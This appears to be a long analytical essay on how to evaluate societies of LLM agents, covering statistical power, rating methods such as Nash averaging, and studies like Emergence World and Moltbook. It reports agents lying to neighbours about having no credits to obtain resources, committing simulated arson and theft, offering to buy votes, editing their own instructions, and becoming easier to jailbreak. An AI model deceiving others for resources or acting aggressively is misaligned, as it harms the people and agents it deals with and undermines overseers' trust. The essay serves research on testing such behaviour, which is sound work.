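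*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests a more drastic test, using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B. Their training data shouldn't include experiments devised later. But these models would also differ from current ones in many other ways, so a different result wouldn't prove that recall of the experiment had caused the original one.

### When a change of layout changes the result

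*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much results depend on choices that look trivial. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every agent had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table.

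gpt-5.2 agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose. Each condition had 30 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The same change made a difference of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek would therefore have missed the effect of layout.

Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which small differences grow through repeated interaction. This experiment is weak evidence for growth, because both agents had the new layout for the whole game. It does show that layout can work like an instruction. To test for growth, researchers could change one word in one message in the village and measure how far the two versions drift apart. They would then need to compare that difference with the difference between unaltered runs that vary only in their random seed,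 the number that determines a program's random choices.

Sensitivity to a simulation's settings can be informative when real societies vary in the same way. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation posted on a social network. When the researchers increased the number of posts in each agent's feed from five to ten, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 54% to 57%. Real platforms also differ in how many posts they show, so this result helps establish where a claim about echo chambers holds. But the layout of a persona has no counterpart in a human society, so a claim about people that depends on it is unreliable.

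### What five runs can establish

If a society collapses in 20% of its runs, a team that runs it five times has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no collapse. A team that saw none could say with 95% confidence only that the collapse rate is below about 45%. It would need 14 runs to bring the chance of missing the collapse below 5%.

Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. If both collapse 20% of the time and each has five runs, there is a 17% chance that one will have no collapses and the other at least two, which looks like a real difference. Researchers need about 75 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 20% to 5%. TerraLingua's five runs per condition can therefore reveal large differences in average survival but show very little about rare events.

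Adding agents doesn't make up for having too few runs, because agents in the same run influence one another. For example, a collapse that kills 1,000 agents is still one event.

### Tracing a result to its cause

Repeating a run shows how often something happens, but not what caused it. Sheth and colleagues argue that causes are unusually hard to trace in open-ended systems. Small changes can send two runs in different directions, and researchers struggle to recreate the states a run passed through. Once two runs have diverged, the effect of the original change is hard to separate from the effects of everything that followed. This is a problem for safety as well as science, because some oversight methods rely on comparing outcomes across controlled variations.

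Researchers can save a simulated society and rerun it from an earlier point, which they can't do with a human one. If the models are frozen, the state of the village consists of its memories, artifacts, map and pending messages. Suppose researchers save this state every day, and a booking officer appears on day 20. They can return to day 14 and run the village forward 30 times with the booking rule deleted and 30 times with it in place. If an officer appears in 6 of the runs without the rule and 24 of the runs with it, the rule made an officer much more likely in that village. Restarting from other days would show when the outcome became likely, and repeating the experiment in other villages would show whether the result holds more widely.

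This works only if the researchers can restore everything that matters. OpenLife's agents deal with strangers on the internet, and researchers can't reset those interactions. A company may also update or retire the model that the agents run on. A common structure makes the remaining parts easier to handle. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing simulators as ad hoc and monolithic, and proposes separate modules for the environment, the agents, the simulation engine and the evaluation metrics. Another team could then change one module and keep the rest.

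Researchers also need to check whether a behaviour is social. Agents that run on the same model may agree because they share its preferences. One control is to run each agent alone in its own copy of the village. If 80% of the isolated agents propose a booking rule, then 80% support in the real village needs no social explanation, but unanimous support does. However, isolated agents have less to read, which can change their behaviour. A better-matched control gives each agent messages recorded in a different run, so that it has as much to read but nobody reacts to what it does.

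It is hard to fix hypotheses beforehand when a society invents things nobody predicted. Researchers can still explore half the runs freely, then write down what they expect to find in the other half before they look. This guards against chance differences, which will affect about two measures in 40 at the usual 5% threshold. Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers also register which changes they will try and which results would still support the claim. Otherwise, a researcher whose claim fails a check can decide afterwards that the check was unfair.

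### Claims about people and claims about agents

How closely a society of agents has to resemble a human one depends on what researchers want to claim. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that if simulated behaviour systematically diverges from human behaviour, the patterns may reflect the language model instead of any social process. For example, it says that LLMs produce more uniform behaviour than people do. In a study of people, it would be an error for agents in the village to agree on a booking rule in a day when human villagers would argue about it for months.

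When a study is about the agents themselves, their quick agreement is a finding. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes studies of groups of machines that aren't meant to mirror human groups, so its low scores for realism are not a criticism of such studies.

Such studies still need enough runs, and they still need to separate what agents do unprompted from what their instructions tell them to do. If the planned system will consist of identical copies, the test should too. Prompt layout is a nuisance in a study of people, but here it is part of the deployed product, so testers should use the product's layout and test again whenever it changes.

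Safety testers face a different problem when an agent recognises a test, because it may behave well only during the test. The audit's unawareness score doesn't measure whether an agent knows it is being tested. A model may work out that an open-ended village is a simulation without knowing what the village is supposed to demonstrate.

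## Comparing agents when tasks and opponents keep changing

A higher score on a fixed benchmark usually means a better agent, because the questions stay the same. In a society, an agent's score also depends heavily on the other agents. Suppose an agent in the village gets a café table on 70% of the evenings it tries. Testers can rerun the village until they trust that figure and still not know how good the agent is at getting tables, because 70% is impressive against fast neighbours but unremarkable against slow ones. If half the neighbours start using booking programs, the agent's success rate may drop to 30% even though the agent hasn't changed.

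### Running to stay in place

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that organisms have to keep evolving just to keep up with competitors that are evolving too. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can in the Red Queen's country to stay where she is. If all the agents in the village improve at getting tables at the same pace, each still gets one about as often as before.

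Win rates also stay flat if strategies cycle. Agents that book early might lose to agents that buy up bookings, and those might lose to agents that wait at the door. If agents that book early then beat the ones waiting at the door, the village returns to its original strategy after three changes.

To tell improvement from circling, testers can save copies of the agents every month and make the current agents compete against them. These are invented win rates for two villages:

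| Opponents of the current agents | Village that improves | Village that goes in circles |
|---|---|---|
| Current neighbours | 50% | 50% |
| Agents saved one month ago | 60% | 60% |
| Agents saved two months ago | 69% | 40% |
| Agents saved three months ago | 77% | 50% |

The first two rows are identical, so a comparison with last month's agents alone would suggest that both villages are improving.

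A saved ancestor consists of the agent's memory, notes and instructions, plus access to the same model. If the rules have changed since the ancestor was saved, testers also have to decide which rules to use. An agent saved in January doesn't know the booking rule and will do badly in June's café, while June's agent may not know what to do in a café without bookings. Testers should therefore run the contest under both sets. Even then, the result covers only opponents the village has already produced.

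### Programs that fight their ancestors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to be the last one running by crashing the others. At every moment, the surviving warriors split the points equally. In a duel worth 2 points, a warrior that crashes halfway through gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

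A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the method searched for a new warrior that could beat the champions of the earlier rounds, which no longer changed. It used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found of each of many kinds instead of one overall best. The method grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they touched. The search performed significantly worse when it kept only the single best warrior.

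They first ran a version with a fixed target, evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. On average, a single evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9% of them, so most were specialized against the opponent they had evolved to beat.

The researchers then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions of each round against 317 human-written warriors. The share that a champion defeated or tied with rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior defeated 80% of the human ones outright. Requiring each new warrior to face ten earlier champions instead of one led to 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

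The claim of progress is convincing because it rests on results against the human warriors, which never changed. A champion that beats all its ancestors might still have become worse against all other opponents.

As they got stronger, the warriors from different starting points also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code stayed as varied as before. Some slowing within a run is built into the method, because each new champion is a smaller share of a growing pool of opponents, but that doesn't explain why separate runs drifted towards the same behaviour. The drift was weak, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Still, it suggests that competition alone may not keep a society inventive.

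### How a copy changes the ranking

Most comparisons average an agent's results over all its opponents. In rock, paper, scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, all three moves average 0. The table below adds a second copy of rock and counts each move's result against itself as 0:

| | Rock | Second rock | Paper | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
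| Second rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1/4 |

Paper now looks like the best move and scissors like the worst, although no move has changed. This can easily happen in a society whose agents reproduce, as in TerraLingua, because a large family of similar agents raises the average score of any agent that can exploit them.

If half the village plays rock, the average correctly predicts that paper will do well there. But it is misleading if the tester wants to measure skill that should carry over to another village.

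Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, have the same weakness. The system predicts the chance that player i beats player j from the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. If the four players in the table meet equally often, paper settles about 92 points above rock, and scissors about 92 points below rock. The formula then gives paper a 74% chance of beating scissors, though paper always loses to scissors. Because only rating differences matter, all the players can improve without their ratings changing, which is the Red Queen problem again.

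*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle of this kind among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles, predicted the right favourite in all three.

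### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It uses a payoff table of how every agent does against every other. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the table, or a mixture of agents with set probabilities, and the table determines who wins. The method finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads the probability most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mixture.

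In rock, paper, scissors, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/3. After someone adds the second rock, the two rocks get 1/6 each. Paper's rating is then 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0, as it was before. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone, and each other agent's rating is its result against that one.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of this to 54 Atari video games and 20 agents, including a human baseline. One imaginary player chose among the agents, and the other chose the games that were hardest for them. The human baseline tied for first place. They inferred that programs had appeared better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. The tie shows that the best programs of the time had weak spots, but it shows little about how they did on a typical game, because the second player chose the hardest ones.

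*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used Nash averaging to choose test opponents from ten trained teams. The method kept three teams, which beat one another in a cycle that a simple ranking would not have shown.

Three features make Nash averaging awkward for a changing society. First, the equilibrium mixture always has a rating of 0, so the ratings can't show that the whole population has improved unless the table includes saved ancestors. Second, ratings can jump. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents tie at 0, and a tiny change in the payoffs drops one of them to −1.5. A designer who tracks the village month by month could mistake such a jump for a sudden change in behaviour. Third, the method measures agents against a mixture that is as hard as possible to beat, and the villagers may never meet anything like it.

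### Ratings for language models

Public leaderboards let users submit prompts and compare two models' answers, then compute Elo ratings from their votes. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens if developers aim for the highest rating on such a leaderboard. With Elo, each new model concentrated on the skills that the first batch of prompts happened to overrepresent. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the models made this worse. With ratings based on an equilibrium, new models kept improving across different skills.

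The method is a game with three players. Two of them, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer a prompt, and each tries to get the better answer. The third player chooses the prompt and scores higher the further apart the two answers are in quality. The rebel is penalized for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other players keep their equilibrium strategies.

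With a third player, choosing the most even equilibrium no longer protects against copies. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Adding a second, identical "straight" option changes which equilibrium is the most even, so they use a measure of evenness that treats identical options as one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models from 2024 and earlier, with 500 prompts. Without copies, its ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, the model's Elo ranking had fallen sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and they warn that it may have favoured its own answers, so the order of the models is less reliable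 than the finding that the method resists copies.

The ranking also depends on which equilibrium is used. The researchers found 128 mixed equilibria, each giving different ratings, and chose one with a procedure that favours low-risk strategies. Under a looser kind of equilibrium, the top three models tied.

Filling in the payoff table takes many verdicts. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, so eight verdicts per pair on each of 500 prompts come to 544,000. Liu and colleagues say the method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that larger scales would be hard. Moltbook's 200,000 agents would form about 20 billion pairs, and many of the agents would have changed before the table was complete. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reduces the work by estimating the payoffs in each context from whichever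 comparisons are available. A table of pairs would still miss coalitions. The 25 agents of the first village form only 300 pairs, but 53,130 possible groups of five.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may do well with its usual neighbours only because they have adapted to one another. Evaluators can check for this by testing it with partners it has never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) made this a standard procedure for agents trained by trial and error. The agents may practise in a world beforehand, but during the test they meet unfamiliar agents there and cannot learn any further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) compares this mix of agents to immigrants from many cultures arriving in one place.

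*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that adapted the idea to LLM agents. The contest had five mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' interests overlap but also conflict. They included a fruit market where merchants haggle, a labour dispute where workers decide whether to strike, and two villages that need an alliance against raiders. The contest ran on Concordia, software that uses a language model as a game master to decide what happens after each action.

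Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent were the majority and a few unfamiliar agents joined them, which tested whether the group kept cooperating with newcomers present. In visitor mode, the tested agent was in the minority and had to work out the conventions the others followed. Contestants could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with partners they hadn't seen.

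Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points.

All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which is the more lasting finding. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been overfitted to the practice scenarios. A test with familiar partners would not have revealed this.

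Held-out partners also stop being useful once developers see them. The contest's designers based theirs on familiar human types, such as the naive altruist and the stubborn negotiator, but an open-ended society may soon produce types that nobody thought of. Fresh partners could come from a second village that started from the same point and developed separately. Its agents would know how to live in a village but would be unfamiliar with this one. Methods that generate new test scenarios could supply others.

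### When winning is the wrong measure

For all these comparisons, someone has to decide what counts as doing well, because an equilibrium can't be used to determine which payoff is right. Unlike Core War, the village has no clear winner, and changing the payoff can reverse a ranking. In TerraLingua, the societies prompted to be creative rank above the standard ones on artifacts per agent but far below them on survival.

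Smith and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding in advance which strategies in each scenario were cooperative. That works for a strike, where the choice is to stop work or carry on. It is harder for the job of booking officer, which didn't exist when the test began and may help some villagers at the expense of others.

Even when the payoff is agreed, ranking agents by who beats whom can reward the wrong one. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that always defects never scores less than its opponent, so it would top a table of wins and losses, and Nash averaging would put all its weight on it. It would also beat cooperative ancestors and exploit trusting strangers. But a village of such agents earns a total of 2 points per meeting, compared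 with 6 in a village of cooperators. Resident mode would reveal the problem if testers measured the residents' total earnings, because most of the defectors' meetings would be with one another.

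## How well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved society

Testing agents one at a time can catch a village of defectors, because each agent also defects when tested alone. But a village can also do badly when every agent has passed its test. Suppose the café has ten tables and opens seven evenings a week, so it can take 70 bookings. Each of the 25 agents wants to go twice, which would take only 50 bookings, but each books four evenings to keep its options open. The first 17 agents take 68 bookings, the next agent takes the last two, and the other seven get none, even though 34 of the booked tables stay empty. No agent lied or broke a rule, and booking four evenings would have looked harmless in a test with one agent.

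The incentives cause that failure, but agents can also make one another behave worse. A test shows how a model responds to prompts the tester wrote, but in a society other agents write much of the prompt. An agent that would have booked two evenings may book four after reading that ten neighbours booked four, since language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts.

Shared memory lets one agent's mistake reach everybody. If each agent has a 1% chance per day of posting a harmful instruction on the village notice board, a one-day test of one agent will probably find nothing. Over a month with 25 agents, the chance that at least one agent posts a harmful instruction is above 99.9%, and the instruction stays on the board for all of them to read.

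Agents that edit their own instructions can turn a passing reaction into a rule. An agent that loses a table to a cheat might write "always book first and ask later" into its self-description, and every later prompt will include that sentence.

### Five worlds of ten agents

The society run by Grok that died out within four days was part of a larger experiment by Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI for businesses. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each world has ten agents with fixed roles, such as resource strategist and conflict mediator. Each agent starts with three credits, needs credits to recharge its energy, and dies if its energy reaches zero. To earn more credits, agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. They can pass laws with 70% approval. They can also punch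 one another, steal credits and burn buildings, although the tool descriptions label these acts illegal or criminal.

The company ran five worlds for 15 days. In four of them all the agents used the same model, and the fifth combined two Claude agents, two GPT agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. These are the figures from the company's own post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

| Model | Crimes | Survivors | Course of events |
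|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | agents passed many laws |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | all died in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | agents neglected survival and died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | crime rose steeply, then levelled off |

Clay Tech points out in a personal blog post, *I Was Skeptical of the Headline That Only Claude Hit Zero Crime* (2026), that crime and survival were barely correlated in these worlds. The most violent world kept all its agents, while a world with only two crimes lost all of them. Ranking the models by low crime alone would put GPT-5-mini close to the top.

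The company says it ran each configuration "several times" and that the overall outcome was consistent, but it doesn't say how many times. All the figures come from one run per world that it considered representative, and it released logs only for those runs, so outsiders can't check how consistent the outcomes were. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they note that they chose cheaper models over each company's flagship.

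The counts are also uncertain. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper gives 237. The paper lists 28 arsons by one agent, Flora, in a table and 56 in an appendix. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the contrast between 0 and 683, but they make small differences hard to trust.

The prompts pushed agents towards conflict. Every agent had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, but also said that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns about this kind of steering. The prompts alone can't explain the differences between the five worlds, because they were the same in all of them. But some of the differences may come from how readily each model plays an aggressive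 character, which isn't the same as how it would treat a real customer. *Emergence World*, from the newsletter aigovernancelead, also questions the engineered incentives and the small number of agents, and notes that nobody had independently audited the experiment when it came out.

Long exposure probably did not cause the violence either. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But in the Grok world, the fighting started within hours. One agent punched another, who punched back within the same minute, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. A one-day test with ten agents would have caught this. The study had no world with only one agent, so it is unknown whether a single-agent test would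 have caught it.

### Did the Claude agents learn to be coercive?

The company claims that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. It calls this normative drift and concludes that safety is a property of the ecosystem.

The paper's log shows that this rests on little evidence. One of the two Claude agents in the mixed world committed no violations, and the other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions. On day ten, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice.

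Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. If it had been equally likely to commit them in both worlds, and each act were independent, it would still have had about a 26% chance of committing none there. Its three violations in the other world were also part of one quarrel, so they are closer to one event than to three.

Retaliation is also different from learning a norm. Kade may always have been disposed to retaliate against someone who burned its home, but never met an arsonist in the Claude world. That would still be a gap in testing, but a tester could close it by adding an arsonist. If Kade had instead learned theft from its neighbours, we would expect it to steal from agents that had done nothing to it, and the paper reports no such case.

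Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction, committing violations in 4.6% of their actions among themselves but only 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues attribute this drop to the restraining influence of a mostly peaceful majority. But the Grok agents in the mixed world had only three of the ten roles: scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. In the all-Grok world, the early fighting also involved the resource strategist and the conflict mediator, roles that Gemini played in the mixed world. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would show how much of the drop remains.

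The company's post links the levelling off of crime in the mixed world to the deaths of seven agents. Akkil and colleagues mention restraint as one possible explanation, but the plateau doesn't show that the agents became more restrained. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations counted in the paper. A third Gemini agent in the same world committed only three, so the model alone doesn't explain the violence.

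A cleaner experiment would keep one agent's role and model fixed and change only its neighbours, with many runs for each set of neighbours. The mixed world is a good reason to test populations, but until someone runs this experiment, it is poor evidence that bad neighbours make good agents behave badly.

### Lies in the world without crime

The Claude world offers better evidence of a problem that a short test would miss. Its agents told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when they still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues used the world's ledger to confirm 18 such false claims, more than in any other world.

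That ranking is less damning than it sounds. A lie was counted once for each neighbour who received it, and everything the researchers flagged in the Claude world came from about six episodes. That world also lasted much longer than some others. The Grok world had four confirmed cases in about four days, a similar daily rate to the Claude world's.

A language model meant to check every action for violations flagged none in the first nine days of the Claude world's log, but 29 by the end. These were the 18 lies about credits and 11 statements from two declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would respond. Akkil and colleagues say the worlds had largely taken their final course by the end of the first week. This holds for violence, but a tester who stopped the Claude world after a week would have reported no deception. The model may have missed earlier lies,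 because it saw only short excerpts and errors left up to 200 of that world's actions unchecked.

Given the incentives, it is unsurprising that agents lied about their credits. An agent needs credits to stay alive, other agents have them, and it loses nothing by pleading poverty. An agent alone in its world would have nobody to deceive. It is unclear why the lies started so late. The agents may have learned that pleas worked, copied one another, or run into a shortage.

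The researchers' check against the ledger is worth copying, because only 12 of the 28 statements that the model flagged as deception in the mixed world were confirmed lies. The model had flagged some truthful reports of theft and arson as fabrications, so relying on it alone would have penalised agents for reporting crimes. It also found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok world, but across all five worlds the researchers could confirm only two completed deals and no completed bribes. Counting bad proposals can therefore greatly overstate how many are carried out.

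Emergence World also lets agents write core beliefs into a section of their prompt called the "soul", which overrides all other context. Agents can therefore edit their own instructions directly, but none of the study's eleven indicators tracks these edits. Comparing the soul entries of agents that lied before and after they began lying could show whether they had written themselves a justification.

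### What a month of Moltbook shows

Moltbook has far more agents than any of these worlds, and nobody designed it to produce crimes. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments that 148,335 agents wrote in the network's first month. Many of these agents have a public persona description, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each post was in meaning to its author's description.

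Feng and colleagues studied 9,214 agents with a long enough description and at least three posts, comparing posts from before and after each agent's most upvoted post. For 71% of the agents, the later posts were less like the agent's description. Average similarity between posts and description fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities.

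Time could explain at least some of this. Among agents active for a week or more, the average similarity between their descriptions and their posts and comments also fell, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, and this measurement was not centred on a popular post. On 9 February, agents also published more than 356,000 posts, 96% of that day's total, in the fixed format of mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook. An agent that had its most popular post before that day and then joined in would appear to drift however many upvotes it got. The paper does not describe excluding such posts from the comparison. A simple control would measure the change around a randomly chosen post by each agent instead of its most popular one.

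Drift from a persona isn't necessarily a safety problem either. If an agent described as a poet starts writing about databases, it has drifted but hasn't harmed anyone. The result would be more worrying if popular agents had also become more willing to share passwords or dangerous instructions, but this measure can't detect that.

The study's evidence on hostility bears more directly on whether agents imitate one another. When a post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Agents may have been copying one another, but a divisive topic could also have provoked each of them separately. Most hostile comments got no reply, and agents' comments were hostile less often than human comments on Reddit.

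Moltbook may not have been enough of a society to corrupt its agents. About two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of the pairs of agents that interacted commented on each other's posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the network is mostly a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. However, agents can read posts without replying, and attention was concentrated. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to a result cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). A harmful post that reached the top could therefore influence many agents even if few of them talked to one another.

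It is also hard to know which behaviour on Moltbook came from the agents, so a shocking post there is weak evidence of what agents do by themselves. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis of posting times by Ning Li, which found that people had started many of the network's viral phenomena, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook.

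### Must a closed society lose its safety?

Wang and colleagues use Moltbook as evidence for their claim that a society can't keep evolving, stay isolated and remain safe. Their title says that safety is "always vanishing" in such societies. The formal result is weaker. Besides isolation and retraining on samples of N texts from the society itself, it depends on two further premises:

- Some important kind of safe behaviour has become so rare that it makes up only about 1/N of the society's output.
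- When that behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from a sample, retraining makes the behaviour less likely on average.

Suppose refusals to help with a rare kind of poison make up a fraction q of all texts. The chance that a sample of N texts contains none of them is (1 − q)ᴺ. If N is 10,000 and q is 1 in 10,000, this is about 37% per round, so the agents will soon have a round with no examples of the refusal. If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance is below 0.01%. The argument therefore applies to rare behaviour, and we would need a separate reason to expect important refusals to become rare.

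The last premise is the most doubtful. A model that keeps seeing refusals to help with explosives may go on refusing to help with poison. Wang and colleagues allow for this by requiring that similar behaviour be missing too, but they don't measure how similar it has to be. If every kind of refusal helps preserve the others, the sample will almost always contain at least one kind.

Sampling can also lose rare dangerous behaviour. If one text in 10,000 explains how to make the poison, the sample is just as likely to omit it as to omit the refusal, and retraining could make it rarer in the same way. We can't tell from the theorem which loss will matter more.

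The theorem predicts that a society's outputs will move further from an ideal distribution, which doesn't necessarily make them more dangerous. Wang and colleagues show that this distance can increase either because the society produces more unsafe text or because its safe text becomes less varied. A village whose agents ended up saying only "good morning" would have moved far from the ideal without becoming dangerous. Wang and colleagues formally conclude only that isolated societies "typically" move away from the safety standard.

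Wang and colleagues tested this directly by running two self-updating systems for 20 rounds, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them, with training changing their weights each round. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. After every round, they tried to get harmful answers with 50 requests, using a known attack that adds an optimised string of text to a request.

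Both systems became easier to attack. In the one that changed its weights, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the one with memory, but that system lost more accuracy on a test of truthfulness, perhaps because agents saved one another's errors. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that agents became more willing to follow harmful instructions after storing lessons from harmless tasks.

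The experiment supports the practical warning better than it supports the theorem. The starting score of 3.6 means the attack was already effective before the agents evolved. The theorem assumes that agents update by imitating samples of the society's text, but one system learned from feedback and the other wrote to memory. No comparison group received outside corrections, so the results don't show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety, and this could produce the same decline in a system that isn't isolated.

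Moltbook can't fill this gap, because it was open to people and the posts don't show that its agents were retraining their models on one another's text. Some of the paper's examples are also ambiguous. In one it labels a collusion attack, an agent jokingly posted what looked like a secret access key. Other agents joined in the joke, but they also warned against using the key and recommended replacing it, as a responsible person would.

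It is still unwise to let a closed society retrain on its own output, because its designers would be relying on safe behaviour to persist with nothing outside the society to correct a mistake. The evidence shows a risk that designers should measure, but it does not show that safe behaviour is certain to erode.

### Does cooperation make a society safe?

Agents can also make one another behave better. In TerraLingua, agents wrote strategy guides and offers of collaboration, although their prompt had mentioned cooperation as an option. Feng and colleagues examined 886 Moltbook posts in which agents discussed the mbc-20 flood in communities unrelated to tokens. About a third were complaints, some from communities the flood had never reached. Feng and colleagues also cite work by Manik and Wang, which found that posts with instructions for taking action were more likely than others to attract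 replies warning against unsafe behaviour.

These complaints are signs of norms, but the Moltbook figures don't show whether they enforced those norms, since we can't tell if any agent stopped making mbc-20 posts because others objected. Punishment might have more effect in a small society, where agents can remember who did what.

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, an agent gets two more points by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, so a fine of more than two points removes the temptation. Vallinder and Hughes tested punishment by other agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), where agents could donate resources to one another. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did even better, but societies of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not. These models are now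 old, so the result mainly shows that the same institution can help one population and fail in another.

Punishment can also start a feud. In the Grok world, a punch led to a punch in return, and a theft led to threats of a "town-wide conflict bounty". Agents punished one another constantly, but nobody could end the exchange.

The Claude world is the strongest evidence for emergent cooperation. All ten agents survived, and they added 32 articles to their constitution. The company worries that 98% of votes were in favour, which it calls a rubber-stamp dynamic. The voting rule may partly explain this figure. The proposer was counted as voting in favour, so a proposal passed automatically once six other agents had supported it, and up to three opponents might never have voted. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the agents had stopped thinking critically. Although the agents cooperated,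 they also lied to one another for credits.

Sheth and colleagues reply to examples like these that coordination does not establish safety. I think this is right, because cooperation describes how members treat one another, whatever they are working on together. According to METR, which evaluates AI systems, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to attack another company's systems during a security test. Punishment does not establish safety either, since a village can fine agents for admitting newcomers as easily as for stealing.

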